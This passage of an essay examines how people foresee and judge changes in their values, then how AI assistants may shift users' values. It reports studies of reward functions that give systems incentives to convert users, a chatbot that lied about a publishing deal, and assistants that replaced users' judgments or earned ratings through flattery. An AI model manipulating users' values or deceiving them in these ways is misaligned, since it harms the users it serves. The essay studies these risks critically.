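This approach has an additional problem for societies because, as Christiano mentions, early steps can change the balance of power within a group. Suppose a country first gives extra votes to citizens who have studied ethics, because it expects them to reflect better. Those citizens will then have more influence over the second step, and they might use it to restrict voting further. Each step could win a majority of the votes that counted at the time, even if most of the original voters would have rejected the final result.

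## What studies show about foreseeing and judging changes in values

Anyone who approves a series of small changes in her values has to guess how much each one will change her. Psychologists have tested how well people can guess this, though more often for personality and life satisfaction than for values. Other researchers have asked people whose lives have changed to judge their new lives. One economist had thousands of people toss a coin over decisions such as whether to leave a job.

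### How much people expect to change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, compared what people expect of the next ten years with what people ten years older remember of the last ten. In their study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important they found ten basic values, such as success and security. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to give the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others to predict the ratings they would give ten years later. They could then compare 30-year-olds' forecasts with 40-year-olds' memories, for example, since both cover the years from 30 to 40.

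The changes in values that people predicted were smaller than the changes that people remembered. The gap was smaller for older people but remained among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern for personality and for preferences, such as favorite music. They called it the end of history illusion because people of all ages seem to think they have only just become the person they will remain.

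Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on what people remembered about themselves, without data on how much they had actually changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer from a separate survey, which had tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher figure means less change, the survey found 0.52 for actual change, while their own study found 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. But the survey and the study used different questionnaires, and there was no such check for values.

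The forecasts also have a statistical problem. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 5 and has an even chance of rating it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so a researcher would record a predicted change of 0, yet she is certain to change by 2. If *c* is her present rating and *X* her future one, then:

|E(X) − c| ≤ E(|X − c|)

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The two sides are equal only if all her possible changes are in the same direction. People who predict sensibly will therefore seem to expect too little change, even if they are under no illusion. One follow-up study largely avoided this problem by asking 1,163 people directly how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. There too, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported, but the reports again relied on memory.

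Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students rated their personality and values at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their original ratings. On most measures, including values, they changed more than they had predicted and more than they remembered.

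Some of that change may be noise, because people who answer a question twice rarely give identical answers. Molouki and colleagues gave each of two personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, to people outside the main studies. Answers to the longer questionnaire were more consistent, and it was also the only measure in the main studies that did not fit the general pattern. The same problem affects people's forecasts. People probably do expect too little change, but nobody has a good estimate of the size of the error, especially for values.

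The students were also too optimistic. In the first study, personality ratings fell over the year for about half of them, by an average of 12 points out of 100, although these students had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of about 8 points and gained 13 on average. *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better* (Urban, 2025) describes four experiments in Norway and the United States in which people expected more happiness and meaning in the future than they recalled from the past. The woman of thirty who hopes to be wiser at sixty is probably right that she will change, but she may be too quick to assume she would welcome the changes.

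Researchers disagree about whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three rounds of an American survey, about nine years apart, with 2,390 participants. They concluded that most people either predicted correctly or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that individuals' satisfaction can change a lot even when the average stays steady. They reanalyzed the same survey and found that individuals' satisfaction changed by about 0.15 points more than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10.

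The two results are compatible. In Harris and Busseri's figures, 36 percent of people expected too little change, 26 percent expected too much and 38 percent were right. Most people did not underestimate change, but more people underestimated it than overestimated it. The reanalysis also compares single guesses with the size of actual changes, so the statistical problem may explain part of the small gap it found.

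In a much larger project, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans to rate how much 25 characteristics change in people in general between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the ratings with eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people. The Americans thought personality traits were among the most stable characteristics, but in the surveys conscientiousness, for example, changed more over a lifetime than self-esteem did. The comparison is only relative because a rating from 0 to 11 cannot be converted into an amount of change.

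Values may be steadier than personality. Of the characteristics Wright and colleagues measured, the closest to a value was how important people said religion was to them. Its average level changed less over the lifespan than that of any of the other 31. But averages can hide individual conversions and losses of faith.

People may also misjudge a future they have never experienced because they imagine it by combining familiar parts. Crockett cites a 2013 study by Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens as a sign that people estimate the value of a transformative choice from what they already value. Barron and her colleagues asked people to evaluate unfamiliar combinations of foods they knew, such as a jelly that tasted of tea. Combining familiar parts may work well enough for a dessert, but it would be less reliable for parenthood and could not help with a value that has no familiar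 parts.

If people do underestimate change, they may fix too much in advance. In another experiment by Quoidbach and colleagues, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago within the week. The band's decline might explain some of the difference. A founder who permanently fixes her society's values could make a similar mistake on a larger scale. But someone who expects to stay the same will also see no need to protect her ideals, so underestimating change could lead people to bind themselves too little as well as too much. Parfit's young Russian foresaw that his ideals might change, which these studies suggest few people do.

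### Whether experience improves judgment or people just adapt

People who have been through a change know things that outsiders do not, but they may also have got used to their new lives. People with disabilities and outsiders, for example, often disagree about how good life with a disability is. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people paralyzed in accidents, who rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5 on average, against 3.82 for a comparison group of 22. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in *The Disability Paradox* (1999) that just over half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed called their quality of life good or excellent.

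Outsiders may expect disability to be worse than disabled people report because they think mostly about what a person has lost and little about the work, friendships and pleasures she still has. If so, disabled people are better informed. But adaptation can be incomplete. Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain since before they became disabled, and found lasting drops in life satisfaction. Comparing people with their own earlier answers is stronger evidence than a single round of interviews, but it cannot rule out that they came to use the scale differently.

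*Misremembering Colostomies?*, by Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006), helps to separate learning from adaptation. It compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. If the current patients' higher ratings came only from knowledge gained by experience, one would expect the former patients to share them. The ratings seem to have depended partly on the life people were living when asked. But the former patients may have remembered the experience badly, or had less time to get used to it.

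Letting the experienced person decide is a problem because she has lived both lives but judges both by the values she holds now. A deaf man considering an implant could consult people who now value hearing and Deaf people who value the life they have, but neither group would be neutral. He could still learn a good deal from both about daily life, and he might trust their descriptions more than their overall ratings.

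Researchers can rarely induce transformative experiences, though Crockett names studies of psychedelic drugs as a notable exception. In one such study, Roland Griffiths and colleagues (2006) gave 36 volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of some hallucinogenic mushrooms. Two months later, about two-thirds rated the session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. They may have learned something important, or the drug may have made whatever they experienced seem important. Their ratings fit both explanations. The same ambiguity arises with the machine in Carlsmith's essay that makes people value bliss above everything else.

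Becoming a parent also changes many people's values, and some regret it afterwards. Konrad Piotrowski (2021) surveyed two national samples of young adults in Poland and found that 13.6 percent of the parents in one and 10.7 percent in the other regretted having children. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 7 percent of American parents aged 45 or over said they would have no children if they could start again. Some parents may have hidden their regret, since many people find it shocking. Recommending childlessness on the basis of these figures would also require comparable figures for people who regret having no children.

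A person can acquire a parent's values and still regret becoming a parent. The sociologist Orna Donath (2015) interviewed 23 Israeli mothers who regretted becoming mothers, and many of them distinguished their love for their children from their regret about motherhood. A person can come to care deeply about something new and still judge by her other values that the change was a mistake. Her later judgment is therefore more informative than it would be if people always approved of the changes that gave them new values. For the same reason, a woman deciding whether to have a child cannot count on being glad afterwards, even if she is confident that she would love the child.

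### Whether choosing change turns out well

People who changed their lives probably differed beforehand from people who did not, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to find out whether change is a good idea. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt instead used a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant keeping things as they were. Visitors tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later.

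Participants did not have to follow the coin toss, but those who got heads were considerably more likely to make the change. On important questions, they were also happier after six months than those who got tails. Because chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike on average at the start. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

Researchers can also use the coin toss to estimate how much the change itself affected happiness. As an invented example, suppose heads raises the share of people who make a change by 25 percentage points and average happiness by 0.5 points. If the coin affects happiness only by affecting what people do, the whole gain comes from the quarter whose decision it swayed, and their average gain is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 points. The assumption could fail if, for example, people who ignored the coin kept worrying that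 they should have followed it.

Levitt's participants were unusual in being undecided and willing to consult a coin. The estimate applies to those who would follow the coin toss, not to someone with good reasons to stay where she is. Some participants did not answer the later surveys, and those who were pleased with their decision may have been more willing to reply. Levitt also asked friends or relatives about some participants, as a partial check on their own reports.

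Six months is long enough to get over quitting a job, but probably too short to show how a person's values will settle. Levitt also mainly measured reported happiness. The boring father Ullmann-Margalit describes would have counted as a success on that measure, although he became what he had hoped not to be. The experiment gives undecided people some reason to worry less about change, but it isn't evidence that someone who dislikes what she would become is wrong to refuse.

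### What people base such choices on

Paul's argument assumes that people decide mainly by what a new life would be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018) tested this assumption in *Transformative Decisions*. They accept that people can't know the subjective value of parenthood in advance, but argue that this matters only if it could change their decision. In their example, Mary considers her partner's wishes, the cost and what being a parent would feel like. Her partner very much wants a child, and the couple's finances favor neither option.

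| Consideration | Weight | Points for having a child | Points for having no child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's wishes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| What it would feel like | 0.25 | Unknown | Unknown |

Based on what Mary knows, having a child scores 0.575 and having no child scores 0.175. Even if the unknown 0.25 all went to having no child, that option would reach only 0.425, so she can choose rationally without knowing what parenthood would feel like. If the unknown part had a weight of more than one half, it could always reverse the result.

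To find out how much weight people give different considerations, Reuter and Messerli recruited 181 people online and gave each one an imaginary decision. For the decision about parenthood, they analyzed answers from 53 people without children, who rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Imagining what parenthood would feel like scored 7.68, behind discussing it with a partner, financial cost and fit with other goals, though the differences among these four were not significant. On average, imagining the experience received 17 percent of the total weight. Using these weights, and assuming that each of the other five considerations was equally likely to favor either option, they calculated that people could decide without imagining the experience about 65 percent of the time.

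The 17 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who gave all six considerations the same rating would give each of them 16.7 percent of the weight. A participant who rated what parenthood feels like at 10 could put at least half the weight on it only by giving the other five no more than 10 points in total. The low share depends heavily on how many considerations the researchers listed. Some items, such as reading about the pros and cons of having a baby, are ways of finding things out rather than separate things to value. A person might read about parenthood to learn what it is like.

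Zoh, Paul and Crockett raised another difficulty in *How the Evaluability Bias Shapes Transformative Decisions* (2024). Evaluability bias is a tendency to give less weight to whatever is hard to evaluate. If it affects these ratings, people may focus on cost because they can look it up, even though what their life will be like matters more to them. Reuter and Messerli have shown that people say they care about many things when they choose. This weakens Paul's description of how most people decide, but it doesn't show that the part people cannot know is usually too small to matter.

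In the vampire case, by contrast, the 39 participants gave the highest importance score, 7.18, to whether they would be happy to become someone with different preferences. This is close to Paul's suggestion that people should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. People may find that question more natural when the choice is imaginary and has few practical consequences than when they have to consider practical matters such as paying rent.

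People may also care about how they decide. In five experiments, Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo (2022) examined when people think they should decide by intuition rather than careful analysis. Participants favored intuition more when it mattered that a choice be authentic, or true to the person making it. Making authenticity seem more important also changed how willing they were to accept expert advice. This suggests that many people share Paul's unease about Sally, who gives up her wish for a child because of research. But this preference does not make intuition reliable, and a person's gut feeling about an unfamiliar life still comes from the values she already has.

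### Better values and changing societies

To decide which changes in the students counted as improvements, Molouki and colleagues asked 100 other people how pleased they would be by an increase in each trait and value. People generally welcomed increases, so the researchers treated them as improvements, including when a student came to care more about power. In the second study they also used the students' own opinions, and the overall pattern stayed the same. Both standards depended on what the people asked already approved of, and people with different values might have set different standards.

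Better data would not remove this problem. Even if a researcher could randomly assign thousands of people to become parents or remain childless, then measure their values and happiness perfectly for forty years, each group might prefer its own life by its own values. She could not determine from further measurements which group's values to judge by.

Forecasting changes in a whole society's values would need different evidence, because differences between generations and between historical periods may matter most. Wright and colleagues' model set those differences aside to isolate the effects of age. If everyone became slightly more religious with age, but each generation started out less religious than the one before, the society could become steadily less religious even as almost everyone in it became more religious.

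The surveys also cover only a few decades in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences between Japanese and American adults in the end of history illusion, so even the way people misjudge change may vary between cultures. Every questionnaire about values lists them in advance, so it cannot cover values nobody has thought of yet, as data privacy would have been for the twelfth-century abbot's monks.

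## Which of a person's changing values an AI system should serve

An AI assistant that someone consults every day may change their values while helping them, and its designers have to decide which values it should act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a fast-food meal.

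So far this is the problem of Parfit's young Russian and his wife, with an assistant in the wife's place. But the assistant can also affect what Alice wants. Suppose its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and soothing Alice's worries about her health may score better than nagging her about vegetables. Without anyone intending it, she can then go on eating badly and end up truly content, although the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified.

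### A model in which the system can change the person

Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what a system does. Standard methods use a single function that never changes, as if people's preferences never changed either. Earlier researchers had pointed out that this is unrealistic, and Carroll and colleagues gave the problem a formal model that later work has built on. The model has a separate reward function for each state of mind a person could be in. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state of mind θ gives to action *a* when it turns situation *s* into situation *s′*. Another rule gives the probability of each next situation and each next state of mind:

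T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Because this probability depends on *a*, the system's actions can change how the person will later score them. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no single behavior is best under every reward function the person might come to have. Someone then has to choose which function to use, and the model does not determine that choice.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing how her reward functions develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A target gives the system an incentive to influence her if every optimal way of pursuing it changes that development.

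### What each target rewards

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores each showing at −100 before he changes and at 100 afterwards. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state of mind. Suppose a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0 to him in either state, and the system plans for three days.

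| Values the system serves | Score for showing the material every day | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob holds on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows it |
| Those he holds at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Shows it |
| Those he held at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Shows nothing |
| All those he might hold | −300 by his original values, 300 by his changed ones | Shows nothing |

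Serving Bob's values as they are on each day rewards the system for converting him, even though it sounds respectful. The conversion reduces reward by 100 once and then adds 100 a day, so the net gain is positive from the third day onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions. A system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to switch a person from one to the other if the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it.

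Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob here, because the first showing scores −100. It would not protect a reader from clickbait, which satisfies him briefly but makes him trust later recommendations less. A system that looked further ahead would count that loss. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

Serving the values Bob holds at the end is worse, because it gives his original objection no weight. This resembles the rule, discussed earlier, that a person should do whatever she will later be glad she did, except that here the system also chooses what Bob will be glad of.

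Serving Bob's initial values protects him only because he starts out disliking the material. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his values, daily showings would score 300 under the same target. He would recover if left alone, but the system would have an incentive to prevent this, and to convert him again if he recovered by chance. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would keep saying he wanted more. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

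Initial values can also require a change that the person will hate. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, but he would come to dislike the life if he became one. An assistant that served only his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

A developer could instead use the values a person would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, but not for improvements the system might help with. Derek's assistant would also still push him into poetry. The developer could also choose one set of values as correct, such as the person's idealised values, but would then need to know which process of reflection produces them, the question Carlsmith could not settle.

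The last row of the table is based on Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They would let a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by some of those values without becoming worse by others. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out nearly everything else. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may be the only permitted policy, and suggest asking in that case whether anyone should build the system at all.

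This caution can also rule out influence that most people would approve of. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but the system now suggests concerts to Callard's music student, who finds them dull at first and later loves them. The all-values rule still forbids this influence, as does serving her initial values. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right target may depend on facts not captured in the numbers, such as, in this case, how the person came to change.

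The model cannot easily include that fact, because Bob can score conspiracy material but not the change from one state of mind to another. He therefore cannot express a meta-preference against becoming someone who likes such material. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences in future work. The model also assumes a complete list of the states of mind a person could reach, so it does not cover values that nobody has thought of.

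The failures matter because existing training methods resemble some of these targets. Recommender systems that learn from each click roughly serve the values a person has at each moment. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken this to serving a person's final values, since a system can score well by flattering the reader or hiding information before she judges. They stress that these comparisons rely on simplifications. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count.

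### From one user to a whole population

Later researchers have tried to specify which changes in a person's values an assistant may cause, instead of choosing the values held at one moment. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing the whole course of a person's preferences so that it stays coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and so that the person endorses it on reflection. They also separate short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. This distinction helps with Alice's case, since her request for fast food may be a passing want, while her request for help may be a commitment.

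It helps less when a commitment itself changes, or when the assistant has shaped the reflection that leads Alice to endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences partly creates those preferences. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the figures are equivalent. An assistant that regularly asked Alice what she wanted would therefore influence her through its questions.

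Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, study what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant. They simulate 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and represent everyone's values as a point in a space of 60 dimensions. Forty of the dimensions stand for values that matter across the whole society and twenty for those of smaller communities. The main equations are:

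V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)] + social influence + random change

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the set of values that would suit current social conditions. At each step, the assistant moves her values toward M with strength α, while her own experience moves them toward E with strength *w*. The assistant updates M at rate λ. Because M is an average of her past values, it is always somewhat out of date.

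If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a person's values trail behind them. Leaving out social influence and chance, the distance is:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's standard settings, in which α and λ are 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant's pull. Raising α to 0.5 leaves her 120 steps behind, but if the assistant also updated its record five times as fast, she would again be 40 behind. In the simulations, people whose assistants pulled on them more strongly also took longer to recover from sudden changes. They kept using the assistants heavily, because an assistant that shared a person's outdated values still seemed to suit her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

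In another version of the model, institutions also adjust to what people currently value, so when people's values change more slowly, institutions do too. If institutions adjust as fast as people learn, and the other settings are standard, social conditions change at one-third of the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with one-half without the assistants' pull.

These results come from the model's equations, not from observations of real societies. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect value lock-in, but in the basic model it is a delay, because once conditions stop changing, the assistant's record catches up with the person and its pull disappears. The model also assumes that values should move toward E. If a society were losing its respect for human rights, people whose assistants held them back would score badly in the model, though many of us would be grateful for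 the delay. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this.

They suggest that an assistant should loosen its pull, and update its record faster, whenever a person's values diverge from E. This works in their simulation because the assistant can measure the distance to E. A real assistant would need a substitute, such as signs that the person is struggling, and it would have to distinguish someone who has fallen behind from someone who is right to resist. Parfit's young Russian, for example, would appear to have fallen far behind the other landowners around him, though he may be right to resist.

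### Predictions about an unknown life

An assistant may also influence someone by advising her on a decision that will change her. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies Ullmann-Margalit's idea of opting to such advice and argues that a probability or a ranking can make a transformative choice look like an ordinary prediction problem. A student who sees that one career has an 80 percent chance of success may not notice that she hasn't yet asked what success in it would mean to her. She has adopted the system's view of which futures are realistic and worth wanting, even though she seems to choose freely among several options, so by Ullmann-Margalit's standards she may be drifting rather than opting.

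Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The chatbot's lies explain most of the harm, so the case is weak evidence about honest predictions, but it does show how much a system can raise a person's expectations of what his life could become.

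Ji accepts that a system can estimate a student's chances of admission or employment, but argues that no estimate, however accurate, settles what it would mean to become the person who lives that future. This is partly Paul's point about subjective value, and the replies to Paul apply here too. A system that had learned from thousands of emigrants might show a woman considering emigration how people very like her came to value life abroad. This could be better evidence than her friends could give her, and it would partly answer Moss's worry about which group she belongs to.

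But she could not learn from any data about emigrants how much weight, in Pettigrew's sense, to give her later self. If the system chose a weight for her, it would be making the value judgment itself, and she might mistake that judgment for part of the forecast.

The forecast could also help make itself come true. An assistant that predicts she will love her new city can spend the next two years pointing out its attractions. If she is then glad she moved, the prediction was correct, but it is unclear how much of her gladness came from the city and how much from the assistant.

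Ji argues that systems should acknowledge the limits of prediction, which the paper calls existential honesty. An assistant could give the woman its figures for income and loneliness, tell her that her priorities will probably change, and leave her to compare the old priorities with the new. This is sensible and does not require the assistant to withhold useful evidence. Ji's examples cannot settle the empirical question of whether people would notice the difference.

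### Evidence from current systems

Several studies have found that AI systems can change people's opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system that was trying to persuade people reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Until recently, there was little evidence on whether AI systems also change people's values, or whether systems instructed to stay neutral influence people at all.

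In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested both with 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, wrote advice for the person facing each one, and then rated how similar they were to people with various values, each described briefly. In every dilemma, personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay.

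The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to discuss the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The systems were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action or promoting any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

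After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones. Compared with the group that only read, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from ratings of 1 to 6, or about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. All three systems moved people in nearly the same direction. How much participants liked or trusted a system did not predict how far their values moved.

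By the third dilemma, the difference from the reading group had almost disappeared, so the experiment gives no evidence that a ten-minute conversation changes anyone's values lastingly. But a temporary shift still matters if it happens just before a decision, and someone who consults an assistant before every important decision could make all of them while their values are shifted.

The cause is also uncertain. Conversations took several minutes longer than reading, so Rahman and colleagues cannot separate the effect of talking from that of the extra time. No one discussed a dilemma with another person, so a conversation with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect. The researchers found no sign that people's values became more alike in direction, although the sample may have been too small to detect a modest change.

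*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace her own value judgments, or lead her to act against her values. In some conversations, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to her.

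Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

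Their figures measure only the potential for harm, because one conversation rarely shows what a person values or what she did next. They found some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, including one who wrote "it wasn't me". But a user who came to share the assistant's judgment would have expressed no regret, so the study is more likely to identify people who acted against their values than people whose values had changed.

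Users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. People may like being told what to do, and some may have good reasons to defer. Still, a developer who trained a system on such ratings would reward it for taking over users' judgments, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues describe.

### What published principles can settle

Developers train systems on written principles as well as ratings. OpenAI has published a Model Spec for its systems, and Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude. Tomašev and colleagues describe these documents as combining broad objectives, rules, prohibitions, ways of resolving conflicts, and character traits such as honesty and care. Written principles have an advantage over thousands of separate ratings because outsiders can read and criticize the principles and the developer can revise them.

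Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, as quoted by Tomašev and colleagues, says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgment "can adapt to novel situations". A rule that Alice's first instruction always stands would be predictable, but it would bind her even if her doctor later told her to gain weight. An assistant that used judgment could take the doctor's advice into account, but it could also treat her craving as her real preference, which she might find hard to detect or challenge.

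Principles can entrench values too, since one document may govern conversations with millions of people. In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, adding a set of developer-defined values draws different communities toward the same norms, even if people have little influence on one another. They suggest using different principles for different contexts, which would reduce the pressure toward uniformity, though the developer would still write the principles and decide where each one applied.

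A good principle does not guarantee the intended result either. The systems in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had clear instructions not to promote values, but participants' priorities still changed. A developer can forbid recommendations, but anyone discussing a dilemma has to mention some considerations before others and spend longer on some than on others, so the considerations cannot all receive equal emphasis.

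### Why updating the target is not enough

Updating an assistant's record whenever a person's values change may not be enough to keep her values open. Faster updating does reduce the delay in Tomašev and colleagues' model, but their basic model assumes that an assistant pulls people only toward their own past values. The three systems in the experiment all moved participants in a direction they had not chosen.

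It is easy to add such a lean to the model. Suppose the assistant pulls a person toward M + *b* instead of M, where *b* is a small constant push in one direction. If social conditions are stable, and again leaving out social influence and chance, her values settle at:

V = E + (α/w)b

The distance from E at which she ends up does not depend on the updating rate λ, so faster updating would not bring her any closer. With the standard settings, that distance is twice the size of the push. If she learned nothing from the world outside the assistant, *w* would be zero and her values would never settle, but would keep moving in the direction of the push at a speed of αλb/(α + λ). Faster updating would then make them move faster, because the record of her earlier values would hold her back less.

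Nobody knows whether real assistants have a lasting effect of this kind, and in the experiment the shift faded by the next task. The calculation shows only that an assistant can follow a person's values closely while also steering them. At every step its record of her values would be nearly accurate, and she could sincerely approve each update. But these approvals would be little evidence of whether she would have wanted the whole change.

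In this model, the ratio of α to *w*, the assistant's influence compared with that of everything else she learns from, limits the change. To protect reflection, a designer would therefore have to limit the assistant's influence as well as keep its target flexible. The assistant could send her to people who disagree with it, or ask for her own view before offering considerations. Switching to a competitor's assistant might not help much, since all three systems in the experiment leaned the same way.

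Developers could also measure the lean directly by comparing people who use an assistant with similar people who do not, immediately and months later. User ratings are a poor substitute, because they did not track the shift in the experiment and were higher for the worrying conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study. Comparing users with non-users will become harder as fewer people live without AI advice, and even those people will talk to friends who use it.

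An assistant could also keep a note of what Alice said when she first asked for help, including her reasons, and show it to her when she asks for fast food. She could then compare her earlier reasons with her present ones and overrule the earlier ones if she wished. But the assistant would choose when to show her the note and what to say about it, so she should be able to read it without the assistant's comments.
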